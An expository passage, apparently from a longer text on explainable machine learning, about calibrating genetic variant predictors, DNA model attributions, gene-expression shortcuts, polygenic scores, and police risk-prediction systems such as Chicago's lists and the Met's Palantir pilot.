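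The points come from Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker, in *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines*. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.1, so laboratories can add points instead of multiplying odds. Lecture slides from the Mayo Clinic (2026) give 6 to 9 points for "likely pathogenic" and 10 or more for "pathogenic". Evidence that a variant is harmless gets negative points.

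The calculation also exposed faults in the original rules. Two pieces of strong evidence were enough to call a variant "pathogenic", but they give a probability of only 97%. The rules classed a variant with contradictory evidence as uncertain, with no guidance on how to weigh that evidence. Under the formula, two strong pieces for harm and one against are equivalent to one strong piece for harm. That gives a probability of 68%, so the variant is still uncertain. But if a variant would otherwise have 12 points, a single piece of supporting-level evidence against harm only lowers its probability to 99.7%, so it stays pathogenic.

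This is an interpretable model in the sense used earlier, because a person can read every step. If two laboratories disagree about the man's variant, they can find the line on which they differ. The list also shows what evidence is missing. At 68%, the variant needs two more points, so the laboratory might ask whether his relatives with bowel cancer have it too. Mighton and colleagues encourage laboratories to put such suggestions in their reports. They also want laboratories to divide the "uncertain" class into low, middle and high, because the label alone covers everything from 10% to 90% and gives a doctor no idea whether to pursue the matter.

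The multiplication is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two computer programs that both rely on how little a protein has changed during evolution might each give moderate evidence. Multiplying the two would give 4.3 × 4.3, or strong evidence, although both programs mostly measure the same thing.

When estimating whether a variant causes disease, the starting probability matters as much as the evidence. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, a report on a series of blind tests of prediction programs, uses a starting probability of 10% for a patient with symptoms and 1% for a healthy person being screened. Strong and moderate evidence together raise the probability to 90% for the patient but only 45% for the healthy person. This helps to explain why Mighton and colleagues recommend reporting relevant uncertain variants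 to patients with symptoms but generally not to healthy people. In their survey of 828 people, mostly professionals, the few respondents from patient groups generally wanted uncertain results reported more often than clinicians and laboratory staff did.

### Turning a program's score into evidence

Programs called variant effect predictors can score any missense variant, even one that nobody has seen before. Their scores are not probabilities of disease, and for years laboratories relied on cut-offs that the developers had chosen. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, worked out how much evidence the scores of 13 predictors really provide:

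1. They collected 11,834 missense variants that laboratories had already classified, leaving out those known to be in the predictors' training data.
2. They estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are harmful in the general population.
3. For each score, they looked at a group of at least 100 classified variants with similar scores and calculated how common harmful ones were. They corrected for ClinVar's unusually large share of harmful variants.
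4. They set the threshold for each grade where the evidence was strong enough even at the cautious end of the margin of error.

Because the researchers started from a prior probability of 4.41% instead of 10%, they required stronger evidence for each grade. "Strong" evidence had to multiply the odds by 33.5 rather than 18.7. A laboratory that starts from 10% and multiplies the odds by only 18.7 for such a score is therefore being cautious.

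Four predictors, REVEL, BayesDel, MutPred2 and VEST4, could provide strong evidence that a variant was harmful. Scores at the usual cut-offs for three older predictors, SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD, didn't provide even supporting evidence of harm. For SIFT and CADD, a score at the cut-off was evidence against harm. A CADD score of 20, the cut-off for "damaging", multiplied the odds that a variant was harmful by 0.157, which would lower a 10% probability to 1.7%. The yes-or-no label was therefore "damaging" when the score was moderately good evidence that the variant was harmless. Higher CADD scores do provide evidence of harm, but they got the same label as a score of 20.

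AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in 2023 and built on its protein structure program AlphaFold, had the same problem. It gives each variant a score from 0 to 1, and its developers call variants above 0.564 "likely pathogenic". Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, found that a score of 0.564 is not evidence that a variant is pathogenic or that it is benign. The last column applies their points to a variant with no other evidence.

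| AlphaMissense score | Points | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.070 | −3 | 1.2% |
| 0.071 to 0.099 | −2 | 2.5% |
| 0.100 to 0.169 | −1 | 5% |
| 0.170 to 0.791 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.792 to 0.905 | +1 | 19% |
| 0.906 to 0.971 | +2 | 32% |
| 0.972 to 0.989 | +3 | 50% |
| 0.990 or more | +4 | 68% |

Reading an AlphaMissense score of 0.75 as a 75% chance of disease would be badly wrong. Even the highest scores leave it uncertain whether a variant causes disease unless there is other evidence. Bergquist and colleagues object to the AlphaMissense developers' use of "likely pathogenic", because in a clinic the term implies that someone has weighed several kinds of evidence. They also found that AlphaMissense and two other recent predictors were at best modestly better than older ones.

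AlphaMissense doesn't explain a score of 0.99, but a geneticist can see that the score counts for four points and that a good experiment could outweigh it. This seems a sensible way to use a model that nobody can interpret. Strong scores are also rare enough to be useful. Among 300 people with rare diseases, the typical person had one variant with a strong score, and nobody had more than four, according to *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations*.

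### Different genes, different thresholds

A single set of thresholds for all genes can hide errors in some of them, just as a hospital's average calibration can hide errors for a small group of patients. Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026), in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, estimated the share of harmful variants in each of 648 genes and found that it ranged from almost nothing to 32%. In a gene at 32%, one strong piece of evidence is enough to bring the probability that a variant is harmful to 90%.

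They then calibrated predictors separately for 132 genes with enough classified variants. For MSH2, REVEL's general thresholds gave evidence in the right direction for only 53% of the variants whose class was known, compared with 93% for the gene's own thresholds. For the man with bowel cancer, the choice of thresholds could therefore decide whether his score counts as evidence for or against his variant causing disease. The study is a preprint, and a stricter test would use variants that laboratories classify in the future.

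*ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* sets thresholds specific to BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer. An AlphaMissense score of 0.75 or more multiplies the odds that a variant is harmful by about seven, which is stronger than moderate evidence. Under the general thresholds, a score of 0.76 does not count as evidence.

Most genes have too few classified variants for this. Chen and colleagues covered another 2,637 genes by pooling parts of proteins where a predictor's scores follow a similar pattern. Even so, about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar remain uncertain. Data are scarcest for people whose ancestry is rare in genetic research, so they get uncertain results more often.

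The professional bodies are now rewriting their rules to classify variants by points. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, gave the draft rules and the same evidence to specialists at 28 institutions. For 28 of 30 variants, more than 90% of the specialists agreed on whether the variant was on the harmful side, uncertain or on the harmless side. But for four variants, more than a fifth of the specialists disagreed with the class that the rules produced, and three of these variants were classed as "likely benign" because of a single point. This can happen because the formula gives a variant with no evidence a 10% probability of being harmful, which is exactly the line between "uncertain" and "likely benign", so one weak piece of evidence that it is harmless lowers the probability to 5% and makes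 it "likely benign".

### Which letters of DNA matter

Most of our DNA lies outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. Some of it controls how active genes are. Proteins called transcription factors attach to short patterns of DNA letters, called motifs, and switch genes on or off. Neural networks can now predict this activity from a stretch of DNA, and explanations of their predictions mark the letters that influenced them.

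The simplest method is to change each letter in turn and run the model again. A stretch of 500 letters has 1,500 possible one-letter changes. If changing a G to an A lowers the predicted activity from 100 to 40, the software draws that G tall. If the tall letters form a known motif, the model has probably learned something about the protein that attaches there. Other methods, such as gradients and Shapley values, estimate the same kind of influence with fewer runs.

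Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful to the model by changing several of the marked letters together in the model's input. This works better than covering part of an X-ray with a black square, because DNA with a few altered letters still looks like ordinary DNA. They can also change the same letters in a living cell to test whether the model is right about biology. A faithful explanation can fail this second test if the model has learned something false.

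Žiga Avsec and colleagues carried out both checks for BPNet, a network they described in 2021 and had trained to predict where four transcription factors attach to DNA in mouse stem cells. Its explanations suggested that the motif for one of them, Sox2, helped another, Nanog, to attach nearby, but that Nanog's motif did little for Sox2. The researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter the motifs in real cells. Damaging the Sox2 motif reduced the attachment of both proteins, while damaging the Nanog motif mainly affected Nanog, as the model had predicted. They edited very few places in the DNA, so the experiment can't show how often such explanations are right. But it could have proved this explanation wrong, which is rarely possible with a heatmap of a retina.

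Laboratories can also test many DNA changes at once by attaching altered pieces of DNA to a gene whose activity is easy to measure and putting them into cells. In 2019 Martin Kircher and colleagues published measurements of more than 30,000 small changes in 20 stretches of DNA linked to disease, which anyone can compare with a model's predictions. However, a piece of DNA may behave differently away from its usual surroundings.

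AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model from 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA as input. Its developers applied it to mutations from leukaemia patients near a gene called TAL1. The model predicted that the mutations would make the gene more active. Changing the input one letter at a time showed that this prediction depended on a new motif the mutations created for a protein called MYB. Laboratory work had already established the same mechanism in 2014.

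Like occlusion, one-letter changes can miss a feature that occurs twice, such as a motif with a second copy nearby. The models also compare people less reliably than they compare parts of the DNA. In 2023 Alexander Sasse and colleagues tested Enformer, an earlier model, on the DNA of hundreds of people. For many genes, it predicted more activity in people who had less. Even a correct prediction of gene activity is not enough to determine a patient's risk of disease.

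### Shortcuts in gene-expression data

Gene expression is how active each gene is in a sample of blood or tissue. It is usually measured from RNA, the working copy that cells make of a gene. Karim, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Bioinformatics*, imagine a model that uses such data to estimate a 70% probability that a woman has breast cancer. She might ask why she has cancer, or how the model reached its answer. A list of the genes that most influenced the estimate can at best answer the second question, because a gene's activity may be a result of the disease or unrelated to it.

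RNA starts to change as soon as a sample leaves the body, and measurements of it vary with the machine, the chemicals and the day. Researchers call these differences batch effects. If a hospital processes 100 samples from patients in January and 100 from healthy people in March, a model can use batch effects to separate the two groups almost perfectly. Testing it on samples kept out of training won't reveal the fault, because those samples were also processed in January and March.

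*A review of machine learning methods for cancer characterization from microbiome data* warns that The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of tumour data, has strong batch effects linked to the centres that sequenced the samples. If batch and diagnosis coincide completely, as in the hospital example, they are almost impossible to separate afterwards, because removing every difference between January and March would also remove the differences due to the disease.

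Correcting the data can even create a shortcut. In 2023, Abraham Gihawi and colleagues re-examined a well-known study that claimed to identify cancers from traces of microbes in tumour samples. They found that processing the raw data had given each type of cancer an artificial signature, even in the values for microbes that sequencing had not detected, which the models then used to identify the cancers. The journal retracted the study in 2024.

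Disease models can also use personal details as shortcuts. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Augmentation of Small RNA Expression Profiles*, Fiosina, Fiosins and Bonn (2020) predicted which tissue a sample came from with 96.5% accuracy and the person's sex with 77%. They did this to fill in missing records, but a disease model can use the same information. If 80% of the patients in a study are women and only 40% of the healthy people are, a model that predicts sex with 77% accuracy and labels everyone it predicts to be a woman as ill would flag 66% of the patients and 45% of the healthy people. This difference could be mistaken for a weak but real sign of disease.

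Such models can fail on new data. The best depression model in *Integrative bioinformatics and artificial intelligence analyses of transcriptomics data identified genes* used 157 genes and had an AUC of 0.82 on the data it came from. On most of four independent datasets, it did about as well as giving everyone the most common label. The researchers attribute this to batch effects and differences between the groups of people. Overfitting may also have contributed, since a model that uses 157 genes can easily learn chance patterns.

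An attribution list is unlikely to reveal the problem on its own. A hospital's name at the top of the list would make a developer suspicious, but a gene that responds to slow freezing looks like any other gene, and a biologist can usually think of a reason why it might matter. *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling by statistical and machine learning* (Bontonou, Haget and colleagues, 2024) also discusses the limits of treating a model's top-ranked genes as the ones linked to a disease.

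The better safeguards are those applied before anyone tries to explain the model's predictions. Laboratories can process samples from patients and healthy people together in random order. Developers can test a model on data from a laboratory that contributed nothing to its training, much as the wildfire researchers tested theirs on separate neighbourhoods. They can also try to predict the diagnosis from only the date, the site and the person's age and sex. If those predictions are nearly as accurate as the ones from gene data, the list of genes isn't worth interpreting yet.

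### Polygenic scores

Common diseases such as heart disease rarely depend on one variant. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many, often thousands or more:

score = Σ (weight of the variant) × (number of copies the person has: 0, 1 or 2)

Companies often report the result as a percentile. Someone in the 95th percentile has a higher score than 95% of the comparison group, but this isn't their risk of disease. Suppose that a score at this level doubles the odds of a heart attack or stroke. A ten-year risk that would otherwise be 2% becomes 3.9%, 4% becomes 7.7%, and 12% becomes 21%. If a doctor recommends a statin at a risk of 5% or more, the score changes the recommendation only for the person whose risk would otherwise be 4%, although all three people are in the same percentile.

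The scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original research participants, most of whom had European ancestors. In 2019 Alicia Martin and colleagues compared scores for 17 traits, such as height and blood counts, and found them on average about 4.5 times less accurate in people of African ancestry than in people of European ancestry. One reason is that many variants in a score are only markers, which Europeans tend to inherit together with the variant that affects the trait. People in other populations may not inherit the two together.

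The average score can also differ between populations for reasons unrelated to disease. A score that is ordinary among people of African ancestry could fall in the 95th percentile of a European comparison group. Comparing patients with people of similar ancestry corrects the percentile but doesn't restore the lost accuracy. To use the score in a treatment decision, a clinic needs an estimate of absolute risk that has been tested in people like the patient.

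## Policing: risk lists and early intervention systems

Police forces use two kinds of risk system. Crime prediction systems estimate where crime will happen, or which residents will commit it or become its victims. Early intervention systems estimate which police officers are likely to have an adverse incident, such as an unjustified use of force, so that the department can offer them counselling, training or other duties. The two may use the same statistical methods, but their mistakes do different kinds of harm. An officer who is wrongly flagged might have to spend an afternoon on a training course, while a wrongly flagged resident might have the police come to their home.

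The evidence on predicting where crime will happen is mixed. Mohler (2015) reports a field experiment in which software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a police analyst did, and patrols that followed its forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. But *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) notes that the software's developers helped write that study, and that another trial found no fall in property crime. The rest of this section covers predictions about people, where explanations matter more.

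### From fixed rules to a ranking of officers

Most early intervention systems have used fixed rules. The police department in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, which had about 1,800 officers, flagged officers for reasons such as three uses of force within 90 days or two accidents within 180 days. A supervisor then decided whether to intervene. *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (Carton, Helsby and colleagues, 2016) describes several faults in such rules. The rules treat an officer on the midnight shift in a high-crime area the same as one patrolling the business district in the morning. Officers who know the rules can avoid a flag by not reporting an incident. The output is also yes or no, so a department with too many flags can't tell which officers to help first.

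The researchers built a replacement with the department. It works like this:

1. The data are the department's own records, including 14 million dispatches, 1.6 million traffic stops, and each officer's arrests, training and second jobs. From these, the software calculates 432 inputs, such as a sudden rise in an officer's arrests over six months.
2. The label comes from internal affairs, the unit that investigates officers. An adverse incident is a complaint that investigators upheld, a use of force they found unjustified, or an accident or injury they found preventable. Minor violations don't count.
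3. The model estimates each officer's risk of an adverse incident in the next 12 months.
4. The software ranks the officers by risk.
5. The department flags the top *k*, as many officers as it can help.
6. Internal affairs reviews each flag and decides whether to intervene.

The researchers tested the model on later years than it was trained on. The table compares the model with the old rules for the same 1,509 officers, 83 of whom had an adverse incident.

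| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Officers flagged | 667 | 475 |
| Flagged officers who had an incident | 43 (6.4%) | 48 (10.1%) |
| Officers with an incident whom the system missed | 40 | 35 |

The old rules flagged 44% of the officers but were barely better than chance at picking out the 5.5% who had an incident. The new model found five more of those officers with 192 fewer flags, but nine in ten of the officers it flagged had no incident. Incidents also include preventable car accidents, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that a flagged officer is violent.

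This comparison uses past data, so it can't show whether the new system prevented anything. There is little good evidence on the older systems either. Complaints fell in some departments after they adopted a system, but that may be because officers stopped fewer people.

### How internal affairs could use the reasons

Amarasinghe and colleagues use this kind of system to illustrate their five uses for an explanation. For developers, an explanation can reveal that the model was trained on information from after the prediction date. Investigators often take months to rule on an incident. If an officer used force in November and investigators found it unjustified the following June, a prediction dated January should treat the case as open. But the database now contains the June ruling, and a developer who loads the whole record will accidentally train the model on it. The model will then look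 excellent in tests and do worse in real use. If "case status" appears near the top of the list of reasons, the developer has a good clue to what went wrong.

The reasons behind a flag can show internal affairs investigators that it is probably wrong. Suppose six recent complaints account for most of an officer's risk estimate, but the investigator knows that all six came from one chaotic evening at a football stadium. The model counted each complaint as a separate warning sign, though together they may amount to only one.

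The reasons can also suggest a remedy. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest changing an officer's duties, or following stressful calls with quieter ones, if recent dispatches raised the officer's risk estimate and the records show repeated high-stress calls. Carton and colleagues mention a Texas officer who drew his gun on children at a pool party in 2015, after answering two suicide calls earlier in his shift. When Carton and colleagues tried to predict which dispatches would end badly, facts about the call were more predictive than the officer's history. Reassignment is therefore reasonable to try, but the model shows only associations, and officers who get the hardest calls may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

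Flagged officers also have an interest in seeing the reasons, so they can correct a wrong record or change how they work. But an officer who learns that reported uses of force raise the estimate could lower it by reporting fewer of them. Carton and colleagues hoped to show the main factors without giving officers "a recipe" for gaming the system. That will be difficult, because the information that most helps honest officers improve is often also the most useful to dishonest ones. Requiring body camera footage for every use of force would probably do more to prevent underreporting than hiding the reasons.

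Carton and colleagues also treat the department's ready acceptance of the risk factors as a sign that the model is valid. This acceptance shows that police officers found the factors plausible, which is weaker evidence of validity.

### Reviewing 50 flags

Suppose a department can help 50 officers a year and flags the 50 with the highest risk. Without help, 15 of them would have an adverse incident within 12 months, so 30% of the flags are correct. Internal affairs reads the reasons for the flags and drops 22 officers, 20 of them false alarms and two of them true cases. Of the 28 who remain, 13 are true cases, or 46%.

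On average, dropping 22 officers at random would remove about 15 false alarms and seven true cases, so 30% of the remaining flags would still be correct.

The review also leaves two officers without help they needed. The department can make up for this by offering the 22 open places to the next officers in the ranking. If 15% of those officers are true cases, the programme reaches about 16 true cases, compared with 15 without the review. If fewer than 9% are, it reaches fewer than 15.

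We don't know whether real investigators can sort flags this well. A department can't easily find out from its current cases, because an officer who was helped by counselling looks the same a year later as one who was flagged by mistake. It could instead give investigators flags from past years, some with reasons and some without, and compare their decisions with what happened afterwards.

### Counting complaints

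*Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) used records of the 12,000 to 13,000 officers who worked for the Chicago police each year from 2010 to 2018 to predict on-duty misconduct, meaning a serious complaint that investigators upheld. The model had an AUC of 0.752. Among the 1% of officers at highest risk, 12.3% had such a complaint in the next two years, 6.7 times the average. But the top 5% included only 22% of the officers who went on to commit on-duty misconduct, so a department that helped only that group would miss the other 78%.

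Ranking officers by number of complaints in the past two years found about a quarter fewer of these cases than the model did. According to South Seattle Emerald (2024), the researchers calculated that a trained model does better than this ranking only in departments with more than about 500 officers. Smaller departments have too little data, and they account for over 60% of police killings in the United States.

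A flag based on a count of complaints also needs no separate explanation. An officer who is told "you had eleven complaints in two years" knows the whole basis for the flag and can check it. But the count doesn't show how to fix the problem, so the supervisor still has to read the complaints.

Complaints that investigators didn't uphold help predict misconduct, though police unions often object to counting them. Chicago upheld only about 3% of on-duty complaints, and a model that used only the upheld ones lost nearly half of its predictive ability. Another objection is that active officers naturally attract complaints. When Stoddard and colleagues adjusted the risk estimates for each officer's assignment, arrests and similar activity, 70% of the officers flagged for on-duty risk stayed on the list. Where the two lists differed, the unadjusted one predicted misconduct better.

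Some interventions are also worth offering. Stoddard and colleagues cite one randomised trial in which supervisors talked through a recent case with each officer, and use of force fell by up to half for about six weeks. In another, training officers to reconsider their first reading of a situation reduced use of force by 22%. Neither trial shows that its intervention works equally well for the officers at highest risk. Some of those officers may need a different kind of help, since 17.6% of the top 1% for on-duty risk also had an off-duty complaint within two years, such as for domestic violence or drinking.

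### Chicago's list of residents

The same police department had earlier tried to predict which residents would be involved in shootings. In March 2013 it gave district commanders a list of 426 people. The first version of this Strategic Subjects List was a list of likely victims, because it was based on how many people arrested with someone had later become homicide victims, and how many such victims were linked to that person through one more arrest.

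Commanders received the names but almost no guidance on what to do about them. Most told their officers to contact people on the list, either by visiting them or when they happened to see them. Saunders and colleagues, who evaluated the pilot for the research organisation RAND, watched 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and more than two-thirds didn't mention the list. In one district, the commander and a charity worker visited people on the list to warn them of the danger and offer services.

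The evaluation compared people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. A year later, those on the list were no less likely to have been shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to have been arrested for a shooting, although this figure is based on only nine arrests. The police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for suspects, although it was a list of possible victims.

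The scores also made the risk look greater than it was. Some people scored "500+", meaning at least 500 times the ordinary risk of homicide. Only three of the 426 people on the list, or 0.7%, were killed within a year, though the rate was just 0.003% among residents with no criminal record. Of the city's 405 homicide victims, 402 were not on the list.

Later versions predicted whether someone would be a victim or offender in a shooting within 18 months. Their developers reported that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores were involved in gun violence in that time. If that is right, these versions were far more useful. They also showed the risk factors beside the names to help the police choose an intervention, which was sensible because two people with the same score could need different interventions. A man whose score is high because someone has shot him twice may need help to move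 house, while one with several arrests for carrying a gun may need something quite different.

The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the programme had grown to include scores for 399,412 people by July 2018. Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor traffic offence, got a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrests did not. The department left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019. Every sworn officer could look them up, and they appeared in arrest reports and reached prosecutors. One intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was a gang member, but according to the department's data, 16.3% were.

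The scores counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction. People whom the police warned because of a high score could face harsher charges if they were arrested again. RAND evaluated the first version, but the department was using the fifth by the time the report came out, and nobody evaluated the versions in between. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

### Offering services instead

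Researchers in Chicago have also used predictions to decide whom to help. READI Chicago offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change how they react. The programme found some men through a risk model, some through outreach workers who knew their neighbourhoods, and some as they left jail or prison. In 2023 Monica Bhatt, Sara Heller and colleagues published a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men.

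The programme reached men in real danger. In the comparison group, there were 11 cases of a man being shot or killed per 100 men within 20 months. But the trial found no statistically significant change in its main measure, which combined three kinds of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, though this could still be due to chance given the number of outcomes tested. Among men referred by outreach workers, these arrests fell by 79% and the number of men shot or killed fell by 43%, and both results held up after adjusting for the number of outcomes. These declines were concentrated among the men whom the model also rated as high-risk.

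That last result suggests that a model and a person who knows the neighbourhood may choose better together than either does alone, although it comes from only part of a single trial. The trial is better evidence than any about Chicago's list, because the offer was clearly defined and randomly assigned. The result can't be credited to the explanations, because the researchers didn't test whether outreach workers or participants benefited from seeing the reasons for a risk estimate.

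### Police records and their bias

The most serious objection to predicting crime is that arrest data reflect policing as well as crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 drug offences a year, but the police detect 10% in the first and 20% in the second because they patrol the second twice as much. They will record 100 offences in the first and 200 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the second neighbourhood as twice as risky, and if the police respond with more patrols there, next year's records will seem to confirm the rating. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this with drug arrests in Oakland, California. The software would have sent the police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs about equally often.

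An attribution list wouldn't correct this bias, because "four previous arrests" may accurately describe why the model gave a high estimate. The list may even make matters worse by making a biased score look like evidence about the person. An officer who reads "four arrests" will probably think of four crimes rather than four stops on a heavily patrolled street. Listing the outcome of each arrest would help, and would let the person dispute a charge that a court had dismissed.

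One reply is to predict an outcome whose records depend less on where the police look. Hospitals and the police learn of most serious gunshot wounds regardless of how many patrols there are. Heller and three colleagues trained a model to predict who in Chicago would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest estimates, 13% were shot during that period, and the racial make-up of the predicted and actual victims was almost identical. The inputs still came from police records, so the model could miss victims with no previous police contact.

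Officer systems have a similar problem, because investigators may protect well-connected colleagues. Chicago began to uphold more complaints in 2017, after an overhaul of investigations and the arrival of body cameras. Stoddard and colleagues trained one model on the earlier records and another on the later ones. Officers flagged only by the later model went on to commit misconduct at a rate of 22.1%, compared with 6% for those flagged only by the earlier model. The average rate was 2.9%, so the older records were of some use, but the model trained on them missed many of the officers at highest risk.

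It is somewhat inconsistent to accept unproven complaints against officers while rejecting unproven arrests of residents. The best defence is that the standard of evidence should depend on the consequences for the person. An unproven complaint may justify offering someone counselling, but neither an unproven complaint nor an unproven arrest justifies punishment. A department that starts using officers' risk estimates to block promotions would therefore need better evidence than a count of complaints.

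Both groups risk being stigmatised. A technology manager for the Charlotte police told NationSwell that the department didn't want officers to feel "they're being tagged because they've been bad". Calling the programme "support" won't be enough to prevent this if colleagues can see who is on the list. The inspector general recommended giving access only to people who need it and monitoring how they use it. Deleting old flags and telling reviewers how often flags are wrong would also help.

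### The European Union's ban

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or an assessment of someone's personality to predict whether that person will commit a crime. Profiling means evaluating someone by automated processing of personal data. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. It generally doesn't cover predictions about places either.

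Chicago's later lists would probably have broken this rule, at least when used to predict who would shoot someone, because a formula scored hundreds of thousands of people whom nobody had linked to a planned crime. A good explanation would not have made them lawful. Software that the police use to predict who will become a victim of crime is allowed but counts as high-risk. So does software that monitors employees' behaviour, which should include most early intervention systems for officers. The duties for both have been postponed to December 2027.

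### British and American practice

The EU ban doesn't apply in Britain. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that at least 33 UK police forces had used crime prediction tools, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals.

London's Metropolitan Police has also used such software on its own staff. In a week-long pilot in 2026, without telling its officers, it used a system from the American company Palantir to search records of sickness, overtime, expenses, building access and complaints. The Justice Gap's *Met using Palantir AI to root out corrupt officers* (2026) reports that the force was assessing 98 officers for misconduct over abuse of the shift system and had sent prevention notices to 500 more. Feldman's *Met could expand Palantir AI use after rogue officer crackdown* reports that two officers were arrested and that the force called another 30 flags for suspicious behaviour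 "currently uncorroborated".

Most of this was an audit of past conduct rather than a prediction. If the software flags an overtime claim as false, a supervisor can check it against the door records. But the force also told reporters that high levels of sickness, absence or overtime are linked to failures in standards. A flag on that basis is closer to a risk estimate, and it needs reasons and a careful reviewer. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objects to "automated suspicion". According to Meta.mk's *Метрополитенската полиција користи алатки со ВИ за пријавување на несоодветно однесување*, the Federation fears that opaque tools will mistake the effects of an excessive workload for wrongdoing. The force replies that people investigate every pattern and make all the decisions. Adshead (2026), in *Met Palantir pilot*, finds gaps in the pilot's data protection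 assessment, including on transparency and consulting staff.

The pilot contract was worth £489,999, just under the £500,000 at which London's mayor has to approve police spending. The mayor blocked a further Palantir contract in June 2026, and the head of the force said that London would be "less safe" as a result (Wood, 2026, *Met chief says London will be ‘less safe’ after Khan blocks Palantir*). By December Palantir was back for another pilot, and the human rights group Liberty was warning the London Assembly that few people trust the force's use of AI (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*).

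The United States has no national ban on predicting crime, but some cities have banned it, starting with Santa Cruz, California, in 2020. Early intervention systems for officers have spread partly because most consent decrees, which are court-supervised agreements to reform a police department, require them. In May 2025 the Justice Department moved to drop its proposed decrees for Minneapolis and Louisville, which removes one source of pressure to adopt these systems. Chicago must still have one because its agreement is with the state of Illinois.
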